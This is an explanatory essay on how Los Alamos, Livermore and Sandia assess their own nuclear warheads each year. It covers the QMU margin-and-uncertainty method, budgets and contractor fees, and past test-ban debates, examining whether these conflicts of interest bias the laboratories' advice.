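# Conflicts of interest when nuclear weapons laboratories certify their own warheads

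## How are American nuclear warheads certified and assessed?

Three laboratories design and maintain American nuclear warheads: Los Alamos in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore in California, and Sandia, which has sites in both states. Every year their directors tell the President whether the warheads are safe and would work. Contractors run the laboratories for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that funds and oversees them. A director is therefore usually reporting on the laboratory's own product, to a government that pays the laboratory to maintain it. This is a conflict of interest because the director has a stake that could sway the judgement, whether or not it does. People inside and outside the weapons programme have argued for decades over whether that stake has biased the laboratories' advice. Much of the evidence is secret, but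 the government has published a good deal about the procedure.

### The laboratories and the end of testing

A warhead's nuclear explosive package produces its nuclear yield in two stages. The primary contains a plutonium core, called the pit, and the primary's explosion drives the secondary, which releases more energy. Other components control the use, arming and firing of the warhead. Los Alamos and Livermore design the explosive packages, while Sandia designs most of the other components and fits the whole warhead to the missile or aircraft that will carry it. Los Alamos is responsible for the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 missile warheads. Livermore is responsible for the B83 bomb, the W80-1 cruise missile warhead and the W87 missile warhead. It did not design the W80, but took over responsibility for it from Los Alamos in 2005.

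Until 1992, the laboratories could settle doubts about a warhead design with a nuclear test. The last American test, of a Los Alamos device code-named Divider, took place in Nevada on 23 September of that year. Wallace (2018), then director of Los Alamos, counted it as the country's 1,030th in *Developing the Annual Assessment*, but the Congressional Research Service (2025) gives the government's total as 1,054.

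The moratorium that followed has held. In October 2025 President Trump seemed to order new tests, but he left it unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or flights of the missiles that carry warheads (Fortune, 2025). On 2 November his energy secretary, Chris Wright, ruled out nuclear explosions, according to *Resumed U.S. Nuclear Testing*, an analysis from Stanford University's CISAC. NNSA (2026) described its underground blast in Nevada on 30 September 2026 as a chemical explosion meant to improve the detection of other countries' tests.

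Without nuclear tests, the explosive package is the hard part of a warhead to judge. Engineers can test a fuze or a battery on a bench, but they can't test the package that way because its parts interact within a very short time, at temperatures and pressures that nothing else reproduces, and some of the processes inside it occur only in a nuclear explosion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, described this problem in *Nuclear Weapons* (2006). It added that confidence in the warheads had until then relied heavily on the judgement of designers who had seen their work succeed in nuclear tests. Those designers were retiring, and their successors would have no such tests to learn from.

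The government responded with stockpile stewardship, a programme of inspection, experiment and computer simulation that Congress ordered in 1993. Under the U.S. Code's *Stockpile Stewardship and Weapons Production* (2021), its purpose is both to preserve American competence in nuclear weapons and to ensure that the stockpile is safe, secure and reliable without underground tests.

### Why officials do not call the yearly judgement a certification

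The yearly report to the President began as a condition of a treaty. On 11 August 1995 President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and he attached six safeguards to reassure people who were worried about the deterrent. Under Safeguard F, he would be prepared to leave the treaty if the Secretaries of Defense and Energy told him that they could no longer certify high confidence in a weapon type critical to deterrence. The directors of the weapons laboratories were among the Secretaries' advisers on this question, so the laboratories' opinion of their own warheads could lead the United States to leave the treaty. The Senate rejected the test ban in 1999, but the reporting continued, and Congress wrote it into law in the defence act for fiscal year 2003.

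Clinton called the process he created "a new annual reporting and certification requirement", and the first official instructions also used the word "certification". *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020), an account written at Los Alamos, lists a June 1996 memorandum titled *Annual Stockpile Certification* and a March 1997 tasking letter that also referred to annual certification. Officials have since replaced the term with "annual assessment". They explained the change to GAO's auditors, who reported it in *Nuclear Weapons* (2007), the fullest public description of the process.

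Certification, they said, has a technical meaning of its own. It is the finding, by the directors of the weapons laboratories, that a warhead design meets three sets of requirements:

- the military characteristics, which cover what the armed forces want the warhead to do, including its yield;
- the stockpile-to-target sequence, a description of every environment, normal or abnormal, that the warhead may meet between storage and its target;
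- the interface requirements, which concern its fit with the missile or aircraft.

The laboratory certifies a warhead once, and the warhead stays certified until the government decertifies or retires it. The annual assessment covers whether each warhead type still meets its original certification standard and whether a nuclear test is needed to determine that.

A warhead's certification stands unless somebody acts to end it. If certification lapsed every year, a director would have to renew it, and a refusal to sign would leave the warhead uncertified. A warhead that falls short of an original military requirement can also keep its certification if the government agrees to relax that requirement. Laboratory officials told GAO that before asking for a nuclear test they would consider approving such exceptions, replacing components, refurbishing the warhead, or retiring some of the stock. The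 yearly reports list the exceptions.

Usage remains loose even inside the laboratories. In November 2025 Sandia's own newspaper was still writing of the "annual certification" of the stockpile.

Initial certification will soon matter more than it has for decades. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) is developing the W87-1, a missile warhead to replace the W78, and expects to certify it without a nuclear test, although every part will be newly made. Older warheads have designs with a test record, and the yearly assessment determines whether those designs have changed since certification.

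### One assessment cycle

A cycle takes about 14 months, so each one starts before the previous one has ended. In the 2005 cycle, which GAO traced, technical work ran from December 2004 to July 2005. The laboratory directors and the Commander of Strategic Command, the military command responsible for using strategic nuclear forces, finished their reports by mid-October. The package for the President was ready at the end of February 2006. Each cycle produces seven kinds of report.

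| Report | Who writes it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Annual assessment report, one for each weapon type | Technical staff of Los Alamos or Livermore, with Sandia | The laboratory directors, NNSA and the military |
| Red team report | Experts from all three laboratories | The director of the laboratory under review |
| Laboratory director's report, or "letter" | Each of the three directors | The Secretaries of Energy and Defense and the Nuclear Weapons Council |
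| Stockpile Assessment Team report | Technical advisers to Strategic Command | The Commander |
| Commander's report | The Commander of Strategic Command | The two Secretaries and the Council |
| Project Officers Group report, one for each weapon type | A joint group of the military, NNSA and the laboratories | The Council |
| Report on Stockpile Assessments | The Council, for the two Secretaries | The President, then Congress |

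The Nuclear Weapons Council, which appears in most of these lines, is a joint body of the Defense and Energy Departments.

The evidence begins with surveillance, in which staff choose warheads at random from the active stockpile each year, take them apart, inspect them and test them in a laboratory or in flights of mock weapons. If they find something that might affect safety or reliability and needs more study, they open a "significant finding investigation" to establish its cause, extent and effect. Shalles sorts the possible causes into defects present since manufacture, design flaws and the effects of age. The system depends on a steady supply of dismantled warheads, which it lacked in 2007. NNSA officials told GAO that limits at the production plants, above all at Pantex in Texas, where workers assemble and dismantle the weapons, had caused surveillance backlogs that impaired the laboratories'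 ability to make a complete assessment.

The laboratories gather the results into an annual assessment report for each weapon type. According to Shalles, NNSA sends Los Alamos its instructions in January. A first draft circulates within the laboratory in mid-March, and a second goes to NNSA, the other laboratories and the military in late April. The final version appears in late July. The reports summarise work already funded by stockpile stewardship, and nobody carries out calculations or experiments specially for them. Los Alamos has said that its assessment is about 100 pages long and that more than 1,000 staff contribute to it.

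In the years that GAO studied, NNSA's instructions prohibited using the technical reports on each warhead to advocate particular upgrades, facilities or technologies. NNSA probably included this rule because it saw a real risk of such advocacy. It let the laboratory directors choose the format of their own letters, apart from what the law requires.

A laboratory director then has the technical reports, briefings by the warhead managers, and the views of a red team drawn from all three laboratories to challenge the findings. Los Alamos and Livermore also review each other's warheads. The director uses this material to write a letter giving a personal judgement on the safety, performance and reliability of the weapons the laboratory is responsible for. The Los Alamos director signs by 30 September, two months before the legal deadline. Wallace wrote that nobody can change the letter's specifics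 once it has left the laboratory.

The Commander of Strategic Command makes a separate assessment, with advice from a team that meets for a week each June. The team's members are mostly retired from the laboratories and the armed services or have worked for large defence contractors. The laboratories, NNSA, the Air Force and the Navy brief the team, which then tells the Commander how confident it is in each warhead, whether it thinks a nuclear test is warranted and where it disagrees with the laboratories. The Commander adds what the command knows from operations and, unlike the laboratory directors, also judges whether the stockpile is militarily effective.

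The seven kinds of report rely on overlapping evidence rather than seven separate examinations of the hardware. The Project Officers Groups base theirs largely on the laboratories' assessment reports, and the Commander's advisers rely on briefings in which the laboratories take a large part. The military contributes its own evidence, mainly from surveillance tests by the Defense Department and its contractors, but almost all knowledge of the explosive package comes from Los Alamos and Livermore.

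The Council finally writes an executive summary and a joint letter for the two Secretaries to sign. It attaches the reports of the directors and the Commander unaltered, and the package goes to the President and then to Congress. Some NNSA and laboratory officials told GAO that they doubted the summary was worth the five months it took, but congressional staff found it useful for spotting disagreements. Some disagreements did reach the President in the summary for 2005, which noted that the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore differed over whether their scientific tools were adequate, and that the laboratory directors differed from the Commander over the long-term need for nuclear tests.

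The annual assessment process is too slow to warn of urgent problems. Officials told GAO that if a problem suddenly required a nuclear test, they would inform the President and Congress immediately, without waiting for the yearly reports. Preparing the test could take 18 months or more.

### Margins and uncertainties

Los Alamos and Livermore judge the explosive package by a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, or QMU. They began to develop it in 2001 and were still working out its details when GAO reported on it in 2006. Experts first draw up a "watch list" of the factors most critical to the explosion. For each factor they work out two numbers. The margin, M, is the distance between the expected behaviour of the warhead and the point at which it would fail to perform as designed. The uncertainty, U, is the possible error in that distance. Dividing one by the other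 gives what the laboratories called a confidence ratio:

confidence ratio = M / U

The ratio should be well above 1 for every factor on the list.

Suppose, for illustration, that a primary must release at least 100 units of energy to drive the secondary, and that the laboratory expects it to release 130. The margin is 30. If the uncertainty is 10, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3. Now suppose the plutonium has aged in a way that the computer models simulate poorly, and the uncertainty rises to 25. The ratio drops to 1.2, although the expected release is still 130. At an uncertainty of 30, the ratio is 1, and the possible error is as large as the margin.

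A laboratory can raise a low ratio by changing the warhead to widen the margin or by doing more research to shrink the uncertainty. Officials told GAO that they meant to use QMU to direct resources to one or the other, and the laboratories do both kinds of work.

Nobody can measure M directly, so the laboratories use computer models to predict how the package would behave and how close it would come to failing. They check the models against records of the old nuclear tests and add new data from surveillance and experiments on materials. The computers have become much more powerful. Livermore's El Capitan, which began classified work in September 2025, can run 3,000 three-dimensional problems a day at standard resolution, or 170 at high resolution.

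The test records have not grown, and they have gaps. GAO noted that most of the old tests measured broad results such as yield, and that only a few gathered data on the uncertainties in a particular part of the package. Physicists also had no complete set of equations for describing a nuclear explosion from first principles. Laboratory experiments approached but did not match the conditions inside an exploding weapon, so the laboratories had to extrapolate.

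Experts use judgement to choose the factors on the watch list and to decide what counts as failure for each. They cannot calculate a ratio for a way of failing that nobody has thought of. In their 2003 paper describing QMU, the two laboratories called for margins that "significantly" exceed uncertainties but, as GAO pointed out, did not define "significantly". The laboratories also applied the method differently. Livermore started from a list of credible failures, while Los Alamos divided the explosion into stages and asked what the warhead had to achieve at each. They also calculated and combined uncertainties differently.

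Two outside reviews supported QMU but called it unfinished. In 2004, a science council advising NNSA said it had seen no evidence of any way, even in principle, to turn a set of margins and uncertainties into an overall probability that the package would work. In 2005, JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with security clearances who advise the government, reported that for most of the failures the laboratories had examined, the margin was large compared with the uncertainty. It also found that scientists within the laboratories disagreed about whether expert judgement was part of the method.

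That last point bears on the reliability figure that military planners use, which is the probability that a weapon type will deliver its specified yield at the target. Sandia calculates this figure by combining its own statistics on the non-nuclear parts with a probability for the explosive package from Los Alamos or Livermore. If the council was right, the probability for the package must have rested at least partly on judgement. NNSA objected at the time that GAO had given too little credit to a method already in effective use, and the laboratories have refined QMU in the roughly 20 years since these criticisms. The current ratios for particular warheads are classified.

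### The present law and the latest letters

In 2025 Congress moved the assessment statute from section 2525 of title 50 of the U.S. Code to section 6117 of title 10. *Annual Assessments and Reports to the President and Congress*, on the legal website PolicyRisk, reproduces the current text, which keeps the structure that GAO described. The head of each laboratory and the Commander of Strategic Command must assess each weapon type for which they are directly responsible and report by 1 December. They must determine whether any underground nuclear test is necessary and, if so, identify it and explain why other methods would not suffice. They must also identify tests that would be useful but not necessary, and assess how ready the country is to carry them out.

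Each laboratory head must also state whether the scientific tools used in the assessment, which are largely the laboratories' own, are adequate. Each must summarise the red team's findings and every significant finding investigation active in the past year. Any official who thinks something is impairing their ability to judge the weapons accurately must identify it.

The two Secretaries must send the reports "without change" to the President by 1 February, a month earlier than in 2007, but may add their own comments and conclusions. The President must forward everything to Congress by 15 March. If he does not, the laboratory heads and the Commander must brief the defence committees themselves by 30 March, so a President cannot keep their judgement from Congress by withholding the reports. The public cannot read the submission because the law requires all of it to be in classified form only.

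Outsiders therefore learn about a given year's assessment mostly from the laboratories' own announcements. Sandia's director, Laura McGill, signed her first assessment letter on 22 September 2025, which Sandia Lab News reported under the headline *Labs Director 'absolutely confident in the stockpile'*. At least one weapon of each type had gone to Pantex for examination that year, and three independent teams had made their own assessments. The letter also covered the stockpile modernisation programmes, because the weapons they produce will eventually join the stockpile. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's annual report states that the laboratory completed its part of the thirtieth assessment cycle in fiscal year 2025, covering the B83, the W80-1 and the W87-0, and that this included a formal peer review in which Livermore and Los Alamos examined each other's weapons. The report gives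 no ratios, no count of significant findings and no account of any disagreement.

There is no comparable public record of the 2026 letters. If the usual schedule held, the laboratory directors signed them by the end of September, and the Secretaries must send them to the President by 1 February 2027.

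## What is the conflict of interest?

The laboratory directors have a conflict of interest, but this does not show that they are biased, meaning that their stake has influenced their judgement. A surgeon who is paid for each operation has a conflict of interest whenever a patient asks whether to have surgery, but may still give the right advice every time.

Budgets, contracts and organisation charts are enough to establish a conflict of interest, and the government publishes most of them. Bias is harder to establish, because somebody has to compare the laboratories' judgements with the true state of the warheads, or with the judgement of equally expert people who have nothing at stake. Without nuclear tests, the true state of a warhead's explosive package is hard to know, and most people who understand these packages have worked for a weapons laboratory. People can also be biased without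 being dishonest. A physicist who has spent a career on one warhead may find a reassuring calculation more convincing than a worrying one.

The annual assessment can affect the designers' reputations, the laboratory's budget and survival as an institution, and the fee and contract of the company that runs the laboratory.

### Reputation

Los Alamos and Livermore mostly assess their own designs. Roughly every five years during the Cold War, a team from each laboratory competed for the next warhead, and the winner developed it. Harvey (2014) writes in *Perspective* that they competed mainly on design, trying to get more explosive power out of smaller and lighter packages. Harvey, a physicist, worked at Livermore for 13 years and later held senior posts at NNSA and the Pentagon.

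The winning designs had little performance margin. In 2006 Thomas D'Agostino, a senior NNSA official arguing for a proposed new warhead, told Congress that the stockpile consisted of "highly optimized warheads designed to tight specifications", and that any degradation could therefore make one unreliable (quoted in Physics Today's *Future of US nuclear weapons a tangle of visions, science, and money*, 2007). A laboratory that found one of these warheads marginal today would be admitting that a design it was proud of had aged badly.

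This stake is greater for some warheads than for others. Livermore has less pride at stake in the W80-1, which Los Alamos designed, than in its own W87. Rivalry may also reduce the conflict, because each laboratory reviews the other's warheads and can gain credit by finding a fault. But both have staked their reputations on stewardship as a substitute for nuclear testing, and neither would gain if the public lost confidence in it.

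### The laboratory's budget

The United States was spending about $6.7 billion a year on the stockpile and the weapons complex in early 2007, according to Physics Today. Harvey put the figure at about $7 billion in 2014. Congress has since provided far more for Weapons Activities, the NNSA account that pays for the warheads, the production plants and the laboratories' weapons work. The account received $19.3 billion for fiscal year 2025 and $20.4 billion for 2026, and a 2025 tax law added another $3.9 billion. NNSA's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists these figures and requests $27.4 billion, 35% more than the regular 2026 appropriation. Inflation explains only part of the growth since 2007.

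The purpose of the money has changed too. Harvey recalled that by the early 1990s the country had finished its last round of new warheads and had few refurbishments in prospect. Over the next decade or so, most of the effort went into the science of stewardship, while the production plants declined. The laboratories' funding therefore depended on the argument that judging warheads without tests was a hard scientific problem. Today they also have several warheads to work on. NNSA plans to spend more than $60 billion on modernising the stockpile, according to GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), and it expects to run seven warhead programmes at once in 2027.

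Congress may not grant the whole request. In May 2026 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with $22.1 billion for Weapons Activities, 20% less than NNSA wanted but still more than the regular 2026 amount. The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) reported that the bill would cut many programmes but not the one that maintains and modernises the warheads. The committee also noted that NNSA had $2.6 billion it had not yet committed. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released the text of its bill only on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year.

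The research programme is the part of the account closest to the conflict of interest. It pays for the experiments, computers and experts behind the annual assessment, which NNSA describes as one of the key activities the programme supports. The request would raise the programme's funding by 38%, from $3.3 billion to $4.6 billion. Congress would have less reason to fund this research if it thought the warheads were easy to judge, and the programme employs the people best placed to say how hard they are to judge.

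The laboratories depend heavily on weapons money. Nuclear weapons account for 63% of Sandia's 2027 budget request, or $3.5 billion, according to charts by Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2026), a group that campaigns against the weapons programme. Sandia also expects about $1.6 billion from customers outside the Energy Department, such as the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Los Alamos has less other funding, with weapons making up 86% of its request, or $6 billion out of $7 billion, according to the same group. At Livermore, weapons funding would rise from $2.3 billion in 2026 to $2.8 billion, according to the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2026).

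These shares overstate what a single assessment puts at risk. Los Alamos makes pits as well as designing warheads, and demand for pits comes from the military's plans for future weapons, so a favorable letter about the W76 would not close the plutonium facility. The shares measure how much each laboratory would suffer if the country lost interest in nuclear weapons altogether or came to believe that the existing ones needed little attention.

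### Survival as an institution

The United States has two laboratories that design nuclear explosive packages, and each has only one customer for them. If the old warheads needed only routine care, Congress might ask why it was paying for both laboratories.

Officials have taken this problem seriously when choosing what to build. In January 2007 the Nuclear Weapons Council was choosing between Los Alamos and Livermore designs for the proposed new warhead. Physics Today reported that the council was leaning towards a hybrid of the two, which would avoid the question of what would happen to the losing laboratory's experienced designers. Seven years later, Harvey worried that further delay to another warhead programme might make it harder for Livermore to maintain key capabilities.

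Such concern serves the public interest because few people practise weapons design, and a laboratory that lets the skill lapse can't rebuild it quickly. But officials who accept this reason may approve a warhead programme partly for the sake of the laboratory that will carry it out. The laboratory's technical advice then affects its own future, even if the advice is only about the warhead.

### The company's fee and contract

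The government owns Livermore, but a company called Lawrence Livermore National Security (LLNS) manages it under contract, according to NNSA's *FY 2026 Performance Evaluation and Measurement Plan*. Triad National Security runs Los Alamos, and National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia (NTESS) runs Sandia. Each company can earn a yearly award fee, and NNSA decides how much to pay after rating the company's work against six goals.

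| Laboratory | Company | Fee at stake, fiscal year 2025 | Share earned | Part of the fee tied to weapons work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Triad | $28.5 million | 89% | 35% |
| Livermore | LLNS | $51.1 million | 91% | 40% |
| Sandia | NTESS | $10.7 million | 92% | 40% |

The Livermore total comes from *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, an analysis by the local campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs. The other two totals are sums of the amounts NNSA assigned to each goal.

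The person who signs the assessment letter may also head the company that runs the laboratory. Thom Mason was both director of Los Alamos and president of Triad, and Kim Budil was both director of Livermore and president of LLNS. At Sandia, the NTESS board helped manage the change of laboratory director in 2025, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) on the company. A director who also heads the company reports on the stockpile to the government while the government's weapons agency is deciding how much the company will earn.

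None of the published criteria rewards a favourable verdict on a warhead. One objective covers the annual assessment along with surveillance, maintenance and production of the current stockpile. NNSA credited NTESS with completing the 2025 assessment cycle, and a company could presumably earn the same credit for a cycle in which it reported a serious defect.

Other criteria reward the companies for keeping modernisation programmes on schedule, reducing the risk of missing the first production date and controlling costs. NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) on Triad praised the company for delivering its first stockpile-quality pit almost three months early and for helping to bring forward production of a new version of the B61 bomb by a year. It also recorded that Triad had carried out only five of the ten planned hydrodynamic experiments at its main X-ray facility. These experiments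 use conventional explosives to study how a primary implodes, and they supply evidence for certification and assessment. NNSA blamed the shortfall partly on Triad's failure to put enough resources into the facilities that make the test objects. Triad still earned 90% of the fee for weapons work.

A remark about Livermore shows more directly how a fee could affect a technical judgement. LLNS had completed an important test of the W87-1 in the conditions it might meet between storage and target. NNSA wrote in its *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) on LLNS that the test provided confidence in the design, but that the company's "conservative approach to testing" could add to costs and "should be carefully reviewed". The laboratory that must certify the warhead wanted more evidence than NNSA thought economical. NNSA may have been right, since a laboratory can test too much. The remark also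 did no visible harm to the company's marks, and LLNS earned 93% of the fee for weapons work. But the remark concerns how much evidence is enough, and it appears in the document that NNSA uses to justify the fee.

The yearly fee is probably the weakest of the four stakes. At Los Alamos it is about 0.4% of the $7 billion requested for the laboratory in 2027. Performance marks also vary little. Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor's *Most NNSA primes get high performance marks for fiscal 2025* found that contractors across the weapons complex had mostly earned around 90% or more of their fees. One percentage point of the fee is worth only about $285,000 to Triad.

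The contract matters more to the company, which would earn nothing from the laboratory after losing it. In 2025 NNSA extended LLNS's contract without competition, saying this would help it stagger future competitions and attract more bidders. If the company lost the contract, the laboratory would normally carry on under a new company with most of the same staff, so its scientists have much less reason to care about the fee than about the budget. The Senate Armed Services Committee has asked GAO to review how NNSA uses incentives with its contractors, according to the Congressional Research Service.

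### Reasons to exaggerate in both directions

These stakes create incentives for different answers. A laboratory that overstates the soundness of its warheads protects their designers' reputation and supports the case for stewardship, whose central promise is that the country can stay confident in its warheads without nuclear tests. A company with a production deadline has a further reason to play down a problem that would cause delay.

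A laboratory that overstates the problems with its warheads can use them to justify more research, better facilities, a replacement warhead or a return to testing. This also creates work for its designers. People within one laboratory may have opposite interests, since the manager of an old warhead and the manager of its proposed replacement benefit from different findings.

A laboratory's opposing interests need not cancel out, because they can affect different statements in the same assessment. An assessment usually covers both the warheads' present condition and their expected future condition. A laboratory can satisfy every interest at once by reporting that the warheads are sound today and will be at risk without more funding. The first claim protects reputations and stewardship, and the second supports the budget.

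By early 2007, amid the debate over the proposed new warhead, the laboratories had found the stockpile safe and reliable in each of the previous 11 years. During the same period, NNSA and the laboratories warned that repeated refurbishment would introduce many small changes, which would eventually reduce confidence in the warheads and might make nuclear testing necessary. Physics Today reported both positions, as well as the question critics raised: why did the country need a new warhead if the old ones kept passing?

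The two positions are consistent and may both have been true. A warhead can have a comfortable margin now while its parts age, its refurbished components drift away from the tested design, and the people who understand it retire. The laboratories also have to give the warning before a warhead is failing, because a new facility or warhead takes many years to build.

The message therefore can't show whether a laboratory is biased, since an honest laboratory and a self-interested one could both send it every year. A warning is more useful if it names a component, a mechanism and a date by which the margin will become too small, because other experts can then check it. A laboratory can indefinitely repeat a general warning that confidence will decline without giving them anything to check.

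### The rule against advocacy

NNSA has tried to keep requests for money out of the technical evidence. According to GAO, NNSA instructed in the mid-2000s that the laboratories' reports on each warhead should not become "advocacy platforms". Under such a rule, engineers may report that a component is corroding and explain the effects, but should not use the report to argue for a new factory.

It is hard to keep technical reporting separate from arguments for funding. The reports had to describe the surveillance backlogs, and a reader could easily infer from them that the production plants needed more money.

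The rule also did not cover the directors' own letters. A director who honestly reports in a letter that the laboratory's scientific tools are inadequate is also making a case for funding. Laboratory officials told GAO that tools could be adequate even if they could not resolve every question that might arise about the stockpile. Each director therefore had to judge how many unanswered questions would make the tools inadequate.

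The Commander of Strategic Command had more freedom to discuss money, and reported problems that further programmes or funding could address. In its own budget requests, NNSA can also cite the difficulty of assessing warheads. The rule may have improved the technical reports, but it did not change the laboratories' interest in larger budgets.

### One margin, three verdicts

Comparing margins with uncertainties limits how far a laboratory's interests can bias its assessment, because the laboratory must express its confidence in numbers that other experts can challenge. But experts still have to decide how large the uncertainty is. The following example uses invented numbers to show how much can depend on that decision.

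Suppose that a laboratory calculates a margin of 20 units for one factor critical to the explosion. Its staff have identified four possible errors in the calculation, of 6, 3, 3 and 3 units. One physicist believes that the errors are independent of each other and will partly cancel. The usual statistical rule in that case is to square them, add the squares and take the square root:

U = √(6² + 3² + 3² + 3²) = √63 ≈ 8

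A second physicist suspects that the errors have a common cause, such as a flaw in the computer model, and could all push the result in the same direction, so she adds them directly and gets 15. A third agrees, but points out that the plutonium in the warhead is older than any in the test records, and adds another 10 units for effects that the model may have missed. That brings the uncertainty to 25.

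| Treatment of the errors | Margin | Uncertainty | Ratio | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 20 | 8 | 2.5 | Comfortable |
| They may act together | 20 | 15 | 1.3 | Acceptable, but more research would help |
| They may act together, and age adds more | 20 | 25 | 0.8 | The possible error is larger than the margin |

All three physicists have the same data, and each has a defensible reason for their figure. A ratio of 2.5 would suit a laboratory that wanted to defend an old design, while 0.8 would suit one that wanted a replacement or a nuclear test. A ratio of 1.3 would help a laboratory request research money without casting doubt on the warhead's certification.

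Good reviewers can narrow the choice by asking for evidence that the errors are independent, or for an experiment on old plutonium that would replace the 10-unit allowance with a measurement. They can also insist that the laboratory choose its rule for combining errors before it sees the result.

Even a reader with full access to the evidence could not detect bias from a single ratio, but might detect it from a pattern. If a laboratory regularly chose small uncertainties for designs it wanted to defend and large ones for components it wanted to replace, its interests would be a plausible explanation. Somebody would have to compare many classified assessments over many years to look for that pattern.

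### Why mistakes can stay hidden

When someone misjudges a product, the mistake usually comes to light eventually. If a manufacturer exaggerates the strength of a bridge cable, the cable may snap, and before that a customer or competitor can test a sample until it breaks. The equivalent test of a warhead is a nuclear explosion, and the United States has not conducted one since 1992.

Errors in either direction can therefore go undetected. If a laboratory overrates an explosive package, only a nuclear test or a war would reveal the error. If it underrates one, the government may replace the doubtful parts, and nobody will find out whether the old warhead would have worked. Without results, even honest experts cannot learn whether they tend to overestimate or underestimate uncertainty.

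Secrecy removes another check. In open science, a physicist who distrusted a colleague's estimate could ask for the data, repeat the calculation and publish a different answer. Here the data could help another country build a weapon, so the government restricts them to people with clearances. A dissenter inside a laboratory can write to the director but can't publish the numbers in a journal. Even NNSA's grading of the work is largely hidden from the public. In the published copy of its 2025 report on Sandia, NNSA blacked out its comments on the first three weapons objectives, including the one that covers the annual assessment.

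Experiments with plutonium and conventional explosives still provide some check, because they can expose errors in parts of a computer model of the explosive package, though not in the extrapolation to a complete nuclear explosion. In 2025 the three laboratories carried out several full-scale tests on pits, which NNSA described as "foundational to the certification basis of the W87-1".

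## Did the laboratories tilt their advice on nuclear testing?

For many years, the leaders of the weapons laboratories told presidents and Congress that nuclear testing was essential, but in 1995 they agreed to try to do without it. Both positions suited the laboratories, since testing kept their designers employed until 1992 and stockpile stewardship has done so since. Each time, other people with access to the secret evidence contradicted the laboratories, so outsiders can compare the laboratories' advice with that of experts who had less at stake.

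### The directors and Carter's treaty

President Carter wanted a treaty to ban all nuclear tests. As Kincade observed in *Banning nuclear tests*, the emphasis of the debate moved from whether the United States could detect Soviet cheating to whether its own warheads would stay reliable, which was the laboratory directors' area of expertise.

At a White House meeting on 2 May 1978, General David Jones, speaking for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed a test ban. One of his reasons was the laboratory directors' opinion that they could not keep adequate confidence in the stockpile without testing. According to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee and Presidential Review Committee*, Jones conceded that the directors had been considering a treaty of indefinite length, while the officials at the meeting were discussing one of three or five years. They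 agreed to ask the directors again. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, preferred to announce in advance that testing would resume when the treaty expired, partly because this would help the laboratories keep their staff.

The Joint Chiefs and the Energy Department also wanted the treaty to permit tests of three to five kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). Carter had ruled this out by 12 June, when the officials met again. The State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting* records that the energy secretary, James Schlesinger, then argued that the laboratories' ability to retain their skills would depend on whether the ban lasted three years or five.

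Three days later, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore met Carter and objected to a five-year ban on nuclear tests of any yield. *Sunset Law on Federal Employees*, an October 1978 newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, cites a Washington Post report for this account. That summer Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, drew up a *Draft Presidential Directive/NSC*, which Carter marked "ok". The draft shortened the treaty to three years and called for Carter to tell the Senate that he intended to resume testing afterwards unless studies showed that this was unnecessary.

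The directors may have tipped the decision, but the Defense and Energy Departments had already argued for the shorter treaty, and the draft cites confidence in the stockpile as its reason without mentioning the directors.

On 15 August three scientists wrote to Carter disputing the case for testing. Norris Bradbury had directed Los Alamos from 1945 to 1970, Carson Mark had led its theoretical division for 26 years, and Richard Garwin had been a consultant there since 1950. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had worked with Los Alamos since the Second World War, endorsed their letter. They wrote that the laboratories found almost all faults by taking warheads apart, and that it was "rare to the point of non-existence" for a fault found this way to require a nuclear test. Instead, a laboratory could remake the faulty part to its original specification, make a small and carefully reviewed change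 such as a new protective coating, or substitute an explosive package that had already passed its tests.

The three also explained why competent people might disagree with them. They had asked only whether the country could keep its warheads from getting worse if nobody tried to improve them. But the laboratories normally worked to make warheads more efficient, cheaper and safer, and the three agreed that a long series of untested improvements would leave a warhead's performance uncertain. They proposed giving up the improvements. Whether the laboratories needed tests therefore depended partly on whether their designers should keep trying to improve warheads.

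Donald Kerr, the Energy Department's acting head of defence programmes, had said publicly that the laboratories needed occasional tests to check the stockpile. When the FAS asked him whether past tests had been required or merely desired, he said that people had thought them necessary at the time, but admitted that nobody had considered whether the country had another solution. He worried mainly about human error, fearing that a laboratory under pressure might field a new design or a badly reasoned change to an old one.

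### Kidder against his own laboratory

In March 1987 six members of Congress, including Les Aspin and Edward Kennedy, asked Batzel to make Ray Kidder, a physicist at Livermore, available for a study. They wanted him to examine whether past problems showed that the country needed nuclear tests to find or fix faults in the stockpile, and whether inspection, non-nuclear tests and remanufacture would be enough. Batzel agreed and gave Kidder access to the evidence. He also had George Miller, who ran the laboratory's weapons work, prepare a separate report.

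Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) gave the laboratory's case in their *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture*. They answered yes to the first question. Their answer to the second was that experienced scientists could probably manage without tests for a while, but not in the longer term. They thought expertise might start to decay within three to five years, as they believed it had during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961.

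Their best-known evidence was that one-third of the designs fielded since 1958 had later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems. In three-quarters of these cases, the laboratories had found the problem through testing. Their list includes 15 of the 41 designs (37%), six of Livermore's 16 and nine of Los Alamos's 25.

Kidder reached the opposite conclusion in *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*. He found that high confidence in the existing warheads was justified, and judged them robust enough for the laboratories to trust remanufactured copies without a proof test. He reviewed the 14 problem designs that opponents of a test ban usually cited, and concluded that they had "little if any relevance" to the stockpile of 1987. He thought the country needed to do more than stop testing, and recommended a funded programme to prepare the Energy Department to maintain warheads without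 tests.

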